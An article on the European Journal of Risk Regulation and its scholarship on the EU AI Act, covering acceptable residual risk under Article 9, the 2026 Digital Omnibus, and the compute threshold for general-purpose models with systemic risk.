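# The European Journal of Risk Regulation and its scholarship on AI governance

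## The journal and its idea of risk regulation

The European Journal of Risk Regulation (EJRR) is a peer-reviewed quarterly about how law and public bodies deal with risks to health, safety, privacy and the environment. Alberto Alemanno, of the French business school HEC Paris, founded it in 2010 with the Berlin publisher Lexxion and still edits it as of late 2026. Cambridge University Press took over as publisher in 2017. The journal covers medicines, food, consumer products, finance, natural disasters, terrorism and, since 2016, artificial intelligence. Its contributors now also write about the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, which uses much of the vocabulary of risk regulation.

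The European Journal of Risk Regulation publishes both long and short pieces. The March 2019 issue contained research articles on big data in pandemic control and in social casino games, a report on the legal classification of plant breeding technologies, a note on the EU Court of Justice judgment upholding the ban on tobacco for oral use, and a review of a book on new technologies and EU law. The journal's intended readers are academics, professionals and policymakers. New articles have been free to read since the 2025 volume, and the journal waives the publication fee for authors who have neither an institutional agreement nor outside funding. The articles express their authors' views, and the journal takes no position of its own on how Europe should regulate AI.

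### The founding argument

In *The Birth of the European Journal of Risk Regulation*, Alemanno (2010) used the term "risk regulation" for the large body of law that aims to reduce harm to individuals and society. The term covered every kind of threat, industrial or natural, including those people do not choose to face.

Alemanno began his case for a new journal by arguing that this law was arguably the most important and widespread part of the EU's internal market legislation, and that its success abroad had helped to make the EU a regulator for much of the world. Anyone who wanted to understand European integration therefore had reason to study it. Yet scholars studied it sector by sector, and nobody had a unified theory of it. For example, a pesticides lawyer and a medical devices lawyer might both need to know how much evidence a regulator must have before a ban, but each would look for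 the answer in a separate literature. He proposed a new field that drew on several disciplines.

The argument requires only that the same problems recur from one sector to the next, not that risk law be the most important part of EU legislation, which would be hard to measure. The breadth of the definition is a drawback because it covers almost any protective statute, but it also allowed the journal to take up AI later without changing its aims.

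The first issue is 1/2010 and Alemanno dated the editorial March 2010, although the journal's home page gives 2009 as its start. The volume numbers also fit a 2010 start, since 2017 is volume 8. Lexxion published the first seven volumes, and issue 4/2016 carried a farewell editorial before the journal moved to Cambridge University Press.

In the first Cambridge issue, Alemanno (2017) renewed the journal's mission in *The Past, Present and Future of Risk Regulation*. He worried about organised manipulation of facts and the growing acceptance of conspiracy theories, because both undermine the facts on which public decisions rest. He again called for research across law, sociology, political science, risk analysis, economics, psychology and the behavioural sciences, and urged scholars to engage more with the communities around them. He also asked editorial board members how they had come to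 the field, how they would define it and where it should go, and printed 20 short replies. That he was still collecting definitions in the journal's eighth year suggests that the field had not yet developed a unified theory.

### Risk assessment and risk management

The founding editorial starts from a model that many regulators know from the "Red Book", the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983). The US Congress had ordered the study after disputes over saccharin, formaldehyde, asbestos and other substances. The study's committee divided regulation into risk assessment and risk management. Risk assessment uses the available facts to define the health effects of exposure to a hazard. In risk management, officials weigh the policy options and select one, combining the assessment with engineering data and with social, economic and political concerns.

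An assessment has up to four steps. For a food dye, scientists would first ask whether the dye causes a particular harm (hazard identification). They would then work out how the probability of harm changes with the amount a person takes in (dose-response assessment) and how much of it people eat (exposure assessment). Finally, they would describe the nature and size of the resulting risk, including what remains uncertain (risk characterisation). Deciding whether to ban the dye, limit it, label it or leave it alone is part of risk management.

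The committee knew that assessors can rarely complete all four steps using facts alone. Most toxicity data, for example, come from animals at high doses, so someone must choose a mathematical model to estimate the effect on humans at low doses, and science may not settle which model is right. The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy" and blamed part of the controversy over regulation on people confusing them with the broader economic and social choices of risk management. It therefore asked agencies to keep a clear conceptual distinction between assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it. But it advised against moving assessment to a separate organisation, because this would not fix the basic problem of sparse data and would make assessors less responsive to the regulators who needed their work.

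For food, the EU chose the institutional separation that the American committee had rejected. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses the risks, and the EU's political institutions decide on the measures. One example is a dispute over six artificial colours. In 2007 researchers at Southampton University tested 153 three-year-olds and 144 children aged eight and nine, and reported that two mixtures of colours with the preservative sodium benzoate were linked to hyperactivity. EFSA (2008) reviewed the study and found limited evidence of a small effect on the activity and attention of some children. The effect was not consistent across the two age groups or the two mixtures, nobody could tell which additive had caused it, and its clinical significance was unclear. EFSA's panel concluded that the study gave no basis for changing the acceptable daily intake, the amount a person can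 consume every day over a lifetime without appreciable risk.

The European Parliament nevertheless required products containing the colours to carry a warning about hyperactivity from July 2010, according to FoodNavigator's *EFSA lowers ADI for three Southampton colours* (2009). Meanwhile, EFSA lowered the acceptable daily intake for three of the six colours for different reasons. It cut the limit for Quinoline Yellow from 10 to 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight after its panel considered a rat study on reproduction and development that had not been used to set the original limit. For a child weighing 20 kilograms, the daily limit fell from 200 milligrams to 10.

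The label is consistent with the Red Book model. Parliament was managing a risk, and it could reasonably decide that weak evidence about children justified a cheap warning. But the case also shows a difficulty with the model, because the scientific assessment already contained some political judgements. EFSA derived its new limits from animal studies with a wide safety margin for humans, and the width of such a margin depends partly on how cautious the assessors choose to be. The panel made a similar judgement when it decided that "limited evidence" was too little to act on.

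Alemanno already expressed doubts about the separation in his editorial, and later EJRR authors have developed them. In *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation*, Vargas and De Gregorio (2026) distinguish uncertainty, in which people know the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, from ignorance, in which they cannot even list the outcomes. Calculation fails in both conditions, they argue, and scientific judgements become mixed with political considerations and social values, which blurs the old line between facts and values.

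The EU's main legal answer to scientific uncertainty has been the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to act before the science is complete. The European Commission laid down conditions for it in 2000, as Vargas and De Gregorio explain. Officials must first identify a potentially harmful effect, carry out a scientific evaluation and find that real uncertainty remains. Their measure must then be proportionate, non-discriminatory and consistent with earlier measures. They must also examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and review the measure as new data arrive.

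### From nanotechnology to AI

New technology was part of this programme from the start. The first issue covered nanotechnology and animal cloning, both of which raised the question of how to regulate a product before anyone knows much about its long-term effects. Nanotechnology returned in the first Cambridge issue, where Hester, Mullins, Ford and Murphy examined how far manufacturers could be liable for environmental damage and whether they could insure against it. The journal took up AI in a 2016 special issue on machines and followed it with special issues on disruptive technology (2019) and automated regulatory decisions (2025).

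AI remains a minority subject in the journal. The first issue of 2025 opened with the *Special Issue on Charting the Landscape of Automation of Regulatory Decision-Making*, but only three of the twenty article titles in the whole issue name AI, the AI Act or large language models. Several others concern data and online platforms. The rest cover subjects such as carbon pricing for shipping, genetically modified food, Covid certificates, semiconductor supply chains and consumer litigation in China. Counting titles misses articles that discuss AI without naming it in the title, but it gives a fair idea of AI's share.

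Vargas and De Gregorio compare older risk law with three digital statutes: the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, and the AI Act. They find that companies now carry out much of the assessment that public bodies and their scientists used to control. Inspectors can measure a pollutant in micrograms per cubic metre, but no comparable unit exists for discrimination or damage to democratic debate, so assessors of digital risks reason about fundamental rights instead. The usual response to these risks is continuing mitigation, such as monitoring for bias, rather than a ban or a fixed limit.

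Their contrast is most accurate about who checks the evidence. Drug companies also run their own trials, as the two authors acknowledge, but a public agency examines the results before the drug goes on sale. A regulator of digital services usually depends on what the company discloses and often steps in only after something has gone wrong.

Vargas and De Gregorio also distinguish two easily confused terms. Risk regulation makes risk the object of the law and determines which risks are acceptable. Risk-based regulation is a method for allocating effort, in which duties grow stricter as the risk grows, but it does not by itself determine how much risk is acceptable. The AI Act combines the two, and lawyers disagree about how far it can be called "risk-based".

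### The AI Act in outline

Commentators usually describe the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) as a pyramid with four tiers of risk. The top tier consists of prohibited practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. The second consists of high-risk AI systems, which providers may put on the market only if they meet requirements such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. A provider is, roughly, whoever develops a system and markets it, and a deployer is whoever uses it professionally. The third tier carries transparency duties. For example, providers of generative systems must mark synthetic images, audio, video and text as artificial. The fourth tier covers everything else and carries almost no specific duties.

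An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It can have one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. It can also be a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device or toy, or a safety component of one, if the product law requires a third-party conformity assessment.

General-purpose AI models fall outside the pyramid. These models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can perform a wide range of tasks, and developers can build them into many different systems. Their providers have separate duties, and providers of the most capable models have additional ones because of what the Act calls systemic risk.

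The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are general, and technical standards are meant to supply the detail. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission publishes references to them in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a standard listed there has a presumption of conformity, the legal assumption that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. Providers may use other methods, but they must then show compliance without that assumption. Much of the Act's practical content therefore depends on standards that Parliament did not write.

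Those documents came late, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules in response, citing delays in standards and in appointing national authorities. It became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply six days later.

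| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | General date of application, including most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions on certain AI-generated sexual material; marking duty for generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
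| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems under Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems under Annex I |

The Omnibus also changed the substance of the Act. It narrowed the definition of a safety component to systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, which excludes those that serve only convenience or performance. It removed machinery from the Act's direct requirements, and the Commission must write equivalent ones into machinery law by August 2028.

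The new prohibitions cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. They only partly contradict the view that digital law prefers mitigation to bans, because mitigation can still determine whether the ban applies. If a provider did not intend a system to generate such material, the ban applies only where the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate safety measures.

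The dates in the table matter most for new systems. If a provider has lawfully placed one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the European Parliament and Council allow it to keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A company that first sells a recruitment system in November 2027 could still sell it unchanged years later. Only systems intended for use by public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030.

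## Acceptable risk and the AI Act's high-risk systems

The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Article 9 obliges the provider of a high-risk AI system to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to reduce them until the residual risk, the part that remains after protective measures, is acceptable. The Act sets no numerical threshold for acceptable risk, so several EJRR authors have tried to work out how much risk may remain and who should decide.

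In a hypothetical example, a hiring tool tested on 10,000 job applicants wrongly rejects 100 because of bias. It treats career gaps as a bad sign, which penalises people who have been ill or have raised children. After the company corrects it, the tool still wrongly rejects 20. The company must then decide whether it can sell the tool.

### The loop in Article 9

Jonas Schuett published an early full analysis of Article 9 in the journal in 2023. He worked from the Commission's 2021 draft and the amendments then under discussion, and acknowledged that the final text might make parts of his analysis obsolete. The draft did not define risk, so he used the definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writers of safety standards. The final Act defines risk in essentially the same way.

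Schuett saw Article 9 as a backup. The Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and human oversight, reduce many risks but cannot remove them all. Article 9 makes the provider search for the rest and deal with them in a loop:

1. The provider identifies what could cause harm, using incident databases or imagined scenarios, for example. The hiring company finds the bias against career gaps.
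2. It estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The tool wrongly rejects 1% of applicants, and each of them loses a chance of a job.
3. It evaluates whether that risk is acceptable. If so, it records the decision and the loop ends.
4. If not, it reduces the risk, preferably through design, for example by retraining the model. It then adds controls for what design cannot remove, such as human review of rejections, and gives users information and training.
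5. It reassesses the risk, which is now 0.2%, and decides again.

Schuett concluded that a provider must stop developing and deploying a system if no measure makes its risk acceptable. This follows from Article 9's requirement that the residual risk be acceptable, though the article does not say so expressly. The requirement applies to each hazard separately and to the system as a whole, so a system can fail even if the risk from each hazard is acceptable. Schuett considered two rounds of risk management the minimum, one during development and one before deployment.

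The loop works only if the provider looks hard enough for risks at the start. Schuett treated a risk as known if the harm has already happened or is certain to happen, even if the provider was unaware of this but could have learned it with reasonable effort. A risk is foreseeable if it has not yet materialised but can already be identified. Providers need to know when they may stop searching, but a law that let them plead ignorance too easily would offer little protection. He proposed that the greater the possible impact, the more effort a provider must make to foresee it, so a company should find it extremely difficult to argue that a catastrophe was unforeseeable.

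This rule suits Article 9 well, because the article now covers only "reasonably foreseeable" risks and a court will need some measure of what is reasonable. Besides severity, that measure must account for the cost of a search and its chance of finding anything, since a provider could otherwise search forever for remote disasters.

Schuett expected few changes to the draft, and the loop remained. But the European Commission's *Article 9*, the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, differs from the draft in several details. It marks no changes made by the Digital Omnibus, so the differences date from the original negotiations.

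| Subject | Commission's draft (2021) | Article 9 in force |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to identify | Known and foreseeable | Known and reasonably foreseeable |
| Limit on the risks covered | No equivalent | Only risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce |
| Reduction through design | As far as possible | As far as technically feasible |
| Test metrics | "Preliminarily defined" | "Prior defined" |
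| People needing special attention | Children | Under-18s and, as appropriate, other vulnerable groups |

The limit on which risks Article 9 covers could weaken Schuett's rule about stopping. Read literally, the limit excludes any risk that the provider cannot reasonably reduce, so the risks that are hardest to reduce would not have to be acceptable. A court could avoid that result by reading the limit to exclude only risks outside the provider's control. The provider of a hiring model, for example, can correct the model but cannot prevent an employer from ignoring the instructions.

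The change to the wording on test metrics is small but useful. Schuett thought "preliminarily" allowed for metrics that might later prove wrong. "Prior defined" more clearly means that the provider sets its metrics and thresholds before the test. The hiring company should therefore have decided what error rate it would tolerate before it saw the figure of 20.

### How much reduction is enough

Schuett read "acceptable" as calling for a comparison of risks and benefits, within limits set by the Act's protective purpose rather than the company's appetite for risk. He found no guidance on where those limits lie. In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) found the draft's standard for acceptable risk, which was to reduce risk "as far as possible", unworkable.

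Their evidence came from medical devices, where EU law uses the same phrase. The international risk management standard for devices had treated the phrase as similar to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a principle that lets a manufacturer consider the cost of a precaution. The Commission objected in 2010, and a revised version of the standard left no room for economic considerations. The organisations that certify devices then reported that nobody knew where risk reduction should stop. The strict rule also encouraged companies to hide how they weighed costs, with some consultants advising manufacturers to keep their cost calculations in a separate document.

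Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred a test of reasonableness drawn from negligence law, which considers how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, what a precaution costs and how much the precaution reduces the activity's usefulness. For example, a speed limit of five kilometres per hour would save lives but make cars almost useless. By the same reasoning, a provider should not sell a tool that remains very dangerous after every feasible precaution and offers little benefit.

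The obvious objection is that software companies would be making political judgements in which they have a financial interest. The two authors accepted that this was a strong objection and proposed two safeguards. The first is that uncertainty should favour caution. ALARP achieves this by letting a company skip a measure only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk, whereas an ordinary cost-benefit test would let the company skip it as soon as costs exceeded benefits. The second is that regulators and affected people should help decide what is acceptable.

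The legislators accepted only part of this programme. They replaced "as far as possible" with Parliament's phrase "as far as technically feasible", but left out Parliament's proposals that risks be "reasonably judged" acceptable, that experts and outside stakeholders take part where relevant, and that providers weigh measures against a system's benefits. Technical feasibility alone does not limit cost, because a measure can be feasible but ruinously expensive. Other parts of Article 9 leave room to consider cost by calling for "appropriate" measures and an "appropriate balance" in carrying them out, so the text allows a reasonableness test but does not require one.

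Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, reads the final Act as a version of ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). On this view, the prohibited practices are intolerable risks, high-risk systems are tolerable once providers have reduced their risks that far, and most other systems are broadly acceptable. The state of the art, meaning the methods currently available to competent developers, determines what is practicable. The acceptable residual risk therefore shrinks as methods improve, and a bias that nobody can remove today may become unacceptable once a remedy exists.

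He applies the idea to an AI system that balances the load on an electricity grid. After all precautions, a very rare condition could still cause a power cut. If operators of similar systems elsewhere have solved the problem, the provider has probably not done enough. If nobody knows how to solve it, the provider can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable for now.

This gives companies a usable method, but its legal basis is uncertain. Article 9 mentions neither ALARP nor gross disproportion. Teichmann also reads "as far as possible", which still appears elsewhere in the Act, as another way of expressing ALARP, an interpretation the Commission rejected for medical devices. The state of the art also shows only what developers can do, so someone must still judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable after the technical work is finished. If no developer could get below 2,000 wrongful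 rejections in 10,000, the hiring tool would meet the state of the art and still be indefensible. Teichmann recognises this. He would keep a system off the market if even the best methods left an unacceptable risk, and he would probably count systematic discrimination as such a risk.

### Standards and self-assessment

A harmonised standard could, in principle, supply the missing threshold. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing one on AI risk management, prEN 18228. According to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *AI Risk Management*, the draft went out for comment on 7 May 2026, with publication forecast for 30 March 2027. DIN, the German standards institute, listed its own consultation for 11 September to 11 November 2026 (*AI Risk Management*, 2026). As a draft, the text gives no presumption of conformity. A standard on quality management, which covers a provider's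 internal procedures, is further along. Its formal vote closed in June 2026, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

The draft on risk management requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but according to the scope quoted by iTeh Standards, it does not specify acceptable levels. It contains procedures for setting criteria for individual risks and for the system as a whole, and it requires a plan and a file of records. An informative annex, which offers guidance but imposes no requirements, covers criteria for interferences with fundamental rights. Two companies could apparently follow the same procedure for their hiring tools and arrive at different limits on acceptable risk.

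This restraint is reasonable because no single number could suit exam grading, border control and electricity grids. Fraser and Bello y Villarino also doubted that standards bodies had the legitimacy to settle such questions, since they consist largely of industry insiders and have little experience of human rights. Civil society groups often lack the money and status to influence these bodies. The draft instead leaves the decision to the provider, which has a commercial interest in the answer.

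The Act's conformity assessment does little to correct this. Before a sale, the provider must establish that its system meets the requirements, sign an EU declaration of conformity and attach the CE marking. For recruitment and the other non-biometric uses in Annex III, Article 43 prescribes internal control, whether or not the provider applies a harmonised standard. Teichmann writes that a provider which does not apply these standards needs an outside assessor, but this is correct only for biometric systems. The hiring company can therefore judge its own 20 wrongful rejections acceptable, and a public authority might not examine that decision until the tool is on the market.

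### Ebers's case that the Act is not truly risk-based

In *Truly Risk Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the longer version of an EJRR article, Martin Ebers argues that important parts of the Act do not follow the legislators' own aim of keeping rules proportionate to risk. Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, acknowledges support for the paper from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA Europe), a trade association of technology companies, and says that the views are his own. The association's members could gain from lighter rules, which is a reason to test each of his premises carefully, but not to reject any of them.

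Ebers first argues that people take risks to gain something, so a regulator cannot judge a risk without considering what society would lose by avoiding it. For example, some opaque medical AI systems are more accurate than systems whose reasoning doctors can follow. EU medical device law allows a manufacturer to show that such a benefit outweighs the risk, but the AI Act does not clearly allow this.

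The best reply to Ebers is that the word "acceptable" already allows authorities to weigh benefits against risks, as Schuett thought. Ebers himself notes that the Commission must also consider benefits when it adds a use to the high-risk list, but he argues that they should be a separate criterion. The drafting history supports him, because Parliament's proposal to mention benefits in Article 9 failed. His criticism of the wording is sound, but it does not prove that authorities must ignore benefits when they apply it.

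Ebers concludes that the high-risk categories are a political compromise and largely arbitrary. The Commission admitted that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce, and it relied heavily on a public consultation with closed questions and suggested answers. Nobody explained how the Act's criteria for high risk had produced the original list in Annex III. Parliament and the Council later proposed adding further uses to the list, with little justification.

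The facts support the criticism, but "arbitrary" goes too far. Evidence was scarce partly because nobody had to monitor AI systems, and the Act's monitoring duties should produce more of it. Legislators may also act on incomplete evidence, as Parliament did with the warning about food colours. But the high-risk requirements cost far more than a warning label, so they need a better justification. The Commission could provide one by publishing its evidence and method whenever it revises the list of high-risk systems.

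Ebers also criticises the Act's lists of high-risk systems. Annex III classifies a system by its typical use rather than the risk it poses in a particular case. It can cover harmless tools, such as software that finds duplicate entries in a dataset, while a health application that is not legally a medical device can escape the high-risk rules even if it endangers patients. Providers can claim an exemption for low-risk tools, but they must justify and document it, and Ebers thinks this burden should not fall on them.

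A closed list lets a company tell in advance whether it is likely to be covered, and lets duties apply without an authority first investigating every product. Case-by-case assessment would usually be done by the provider, which has an incentive to find the risk low. The exemption removes some of the excessive coverage, and the Commission can amend Annex III, but neither helps a patient harmed by an unlisted product in the meantime. The criticism that the list leaves gaps is therefore stronger than the criticism that it covers too much.

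Ebers also objects that the Act covers predictable rule-based software along with machine learning, that it duplicates other EU laws, and that its category of general-purpose models with systemic risk does not fit his account of risk. The Digital Omnibus has since addressed machinery, one of his examples of duplication. He believes that guidelines, standards and amendments by the Commission could correct many of the remaining defects.

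Ebers's deepest objection is that risk assessment assumes degrees of harm, whereas an act either violates a fundamental right or does not. Risk assessment also considers whole populations, so a benefit to many can hide a grave injury to a few. He draws on the legal scholars Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave, who argue that rights violations cannot easily be ranked from trivial to serious.

The best reply distinguishes interfering with a right from violating it. A camera that films a street for an hour interferes with privacy less than one that follows a person for a year. Courts consider how serious an interference is when they decide whether it is proportionate, and so whether it violates the right, even though their conclusion is yes or no. This reply does not work for rights that allow no justification for interference, such as the right not to be tortured.

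This objection is also hard to reconcile with the one about benefits. If rights are non-negotiable, weighing benefits more thoroughly would make the Act worse at protecting them. Ebers could avoid the conflict by using risk-benefit analysis for physical safety and separate legal limits for rights. He says that other techniques may suit unquantifiable harms, but his proposals for implementing the Act mostly concern better risk analysis and leave this problem unsolved.

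### Measuring risk and protecting rights

The problem arises because, as Vargas and De Gregorio observed, digital risks have no unit of measurement. In their account, constitutional principles such as proportionality and accountability have replaced empirical data as the basis for assessing these risks. They see this change as a response to the power of technology companies as well as uncertainty.

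The change makes it even more important who applies the test. A judge deciding whether an interference is proportionate hears both sides and gives public reasons, whereas a provider applying Article 9 makes a similar decision internally about people it will probably never meet.

Judged by probability and severity, the corrected hiring tool is a clear improvement. The chance of a wrongful rejection has fallen from 1% to 0.2%, and the severity of each rejection is unchanged. Whether the remaining 20 wrongful rejections are acceptable depends on the cost of further correction and on the alternative to the tool. If human recruiters would wrongly reject 60 of the same applicants (also an invented figure), delaying the tool would lead to 40 more wrongful rejections.

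The average can also mislead. Suppose all 20 belong to a group of 400 applicants who took long breaks because of illness. That group's risk is 5%, and everyone else's is zero. A provider that calculated only the overall rate would miss this, so even someone who thinks purely in probabilities should ask for figures by group.

On a rights view, improvement for the other 80 does not excuse the treatment of the 20, because each of them can claim a right to equal treatment, and an employer cannot answer that claim by pointing to thousands of correct decisions. EU equality law sometimes allows a neutral criterion that disadvantages a protected group, if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. But it is hard for an employer to justify rejecting a qualified applicant on that basis. A provider's finding under Article 9 that the residual risk is acceptable would not make such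 a rejection lawful.

The two views can still lead to the same decision before the sale, because nobody yet knows who the 20 will be and a demand for zero risk would rule out human recruiters too. But the rights view changes what the provider must do about the remaining errors. If the provider cannot find their cause, it can offer every rejected applicant a prompt human review and keep looking. If it knows that one feature of the model causes all 20 errors and leaves that feature in place to save money, the probability is still 0.2%, but the provider is knowingly selling a tool that discriminates.

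## Systemic risk and the rules for general-purpose AI models

The AI Act regulates the hiring tool according to its use. That method does not work for a general-purpose AI model, because the company that trains the model cannot know whether customers will use it to build a recruitment service, a homework tutor or a program that searches for security flaws. For the most capable of these models, the Act therefore relies on systemic risk, a concept with a longer history in finance.

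### From banks to AI models

In finance, systemic risk is the danger that a failure will spread until the whole system breaks down. If a large bank cannot repay its debts, the banks that lent to it may fail too, and worried depositors may withdraw their money from healthy banks. A 2010 EU regulation defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy.

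The AI Act ties systemic risk to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market because of the model's reach or actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the companies that build on the model.

In *Regulating Uncertainty*, the Stockholm legal scholar Samuel Carey (2025) shows how far the meaning of systemic risk has widened. Financial systemic risk arises inside the system, from the connections between banks and markets. The AI Act also covers risks that arise from a model's contact with society, such as the erosion of democratic processes or deepening inequality. Carey cites a taxonomy with 13 categories of systemic risk from AI and 50 contributing sources. He considers the systemic risks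 of AI models still speculative, whereas the 2008 crisis left a detailed record of how financial failures spread.

The Act keeps part of the financial idea of systemic risk. If thousands of products run on one model, a flaw in that model can appear in all of them at once. But the Act's definition can also cover a single group that uses a model to develop a biological weapon. That risk need not involve any chain of failing products, so it is "systemic" in little more than the sense that the harm could be very large.

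### The legal test

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning ones that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. This figure is a total for training, though Carey describes it as a number of operations per second.

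A common rule of thumb puts training compute at about 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the numerical values a model learns, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The factor of 6 reflects about two operations per parameter for each token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training process corrects it. For two models trained on 15 trillion tokens, the rule gives:

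- 100 billion parameters: 6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations
- 120 billion parameters: 6 × (1.2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.08 × 10^25 operations

The two models might perform almost identically, but the presumption applies only to the larger one. The smaller one could still exceed the threshold later, because the Act counts cumulative compute, including compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Another 1.2 × 10^24 operations for these purposes would bring its total to 1.02 × 10^25.

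A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission without delay. It may argue that the model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the classification stands, the provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

The Commission can also designate a model that the presumption does not cover, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, the model's autonomy and its number of users. As Carey points out, the Act does not explain how to weigh these criteria against each other. The Commission may amend both the criteria and the compute threshold through delegated acts, which can change the non-essential parts of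 a law without a full legislative procedure.

### Uncertainty written into the law

Carey argues that the Act makes uncertainty a permanent part of the law instead of resolving it. He compares the Act with EU rules on the mesh size of fishing nets, which were meant to let small fish escape. Those rules wrote into law a premise that scientists later questioned, because taking the largest fish could weaken the breeding stock.

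Carey expects the same problem with AI, in a more severe form. The definition of high-impact capabilities is circular because it compares each model with the best existing ones, so it shifts whenever a better model appears. The compute threshold is also backward-looking, because legislators derived it from earlier models. About 25 models exceeded 10^25 operations in 2025, and 63 had reached 10^24 by the end of 2024. The training compute of leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, and at that rate a developer can move from 10^24 to 10^25 in about a year and a half. Borrowing a phrase from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, Carey calls the threshold an "empty formula-like obscurity", because providers cannot learn from it which harms the law is meant to prevent.

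Martin Ebers, who criticises the Act more broadly for linking duties only weakly to risk, objects that this category abandons the approach of regulating AI by its use. Nobody can calculate the probability and severity of harm for a model with no particular use, so the Act refers instead to effects on the EU market or on society as a whole. Ebers also doubts that compute indicates danger, because risk also depends on a model's architecture, training and context, and some smaller models outperform larger ones. He says the threshold was strongly influenced by lobbying from France and Germany, which wanted to keep their start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha below it.

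Ebers is right that these rules work differently from the rest of the Act, but there is a good reason for it. If a model gives attackers usable instructions for breaking into hospital networks, its developer can correct the fault once for everyone. Rules based on use would instead require each company that builds on the model to find the fault and work around it, and many of those companies cannot retrain the model.

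Ebers's doubts about compute are strongest if the threshold is meant to measure danger. The threshold is easier to defend as a filter that selects models for closer examination. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test the finished model. A provider can contest a wrong classification, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below the threshold, although someone must first notice it. Ebers recommends that the Commission use its power to revise the threshold and base the new criteria on real-world evidence.

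Carey considers frequent revision part of the problem, because companies cannot rely on a rule that the Commission designed to change. That is a fair point about long-term planning, but he goes too far in writing that the threshold provides no certainty. The developer of the 120-billion-parameter model can know before training that the presumption will apply. However, the threshold does not specify which risks the developer must then look for or how far it must reduce them.

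### Who decides which risks count

Because of that gap, Carey objects that the Act largely lets the companies that create systemic risk decide what counts as systemic risk. Providers test their own models and helped shape the code of practice, a voluntary text they can use to show compliance. He feared that they would narrow systemic risk to what engineers can measure. The third draft of the code seemed to confirm this fear, since it moved risks to fundamental rights from the list that providers had to consider to an optional one.

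The final code gives providers less freedom than he feared. According to Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), its chapter on safety and security contains a default list of systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control over a model
- cyber offences
- harmful manipulation

Providers must also allow external evaluators to examine models with systemic risk. But the list has no separate entry for fundamental rights, and each provider judges the remaining risk against acceptance criteria it has set itself. Article 9 creates the same difficulty for the hiring company. However, Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) explain in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* that the chapter requires signatories to meet the "state of the art". A provider that lags behind its competitors therefore cannot rely on its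 own criteria alone.

Alexander Peukert, a law professor at Goethe University Frankfurt, has described how the code came about. He co-chaired the working group on the copyright rules, a role that Goethe University's *AI Regulation Made in Frankfurt* also describes. He knows the process first-hand, but he had an interest in its success and did not lead the work on safety. All the chairs signed a confidentiality declaration that lasts until July 2030.

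By his account, neither Parliament nor the Council had proposed codes of practice. The idea apparently came from a November 2023 paper in which France, Germany and Italy called for "mandatory self-regulation" of the models. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, then organised the drafting under great time pressure.

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | The AI Office invites participants and opens a consultation, which brings in 427 submissions |
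| 14 November 2024 | First draft, 36 pages |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft, 66 pages |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft, in four documents |
| 10 July 2025 | Final version, in three chapters, more than two months after the legal deadline |
| 1 August 2025 | The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, publish their assessments of the code as adequate |

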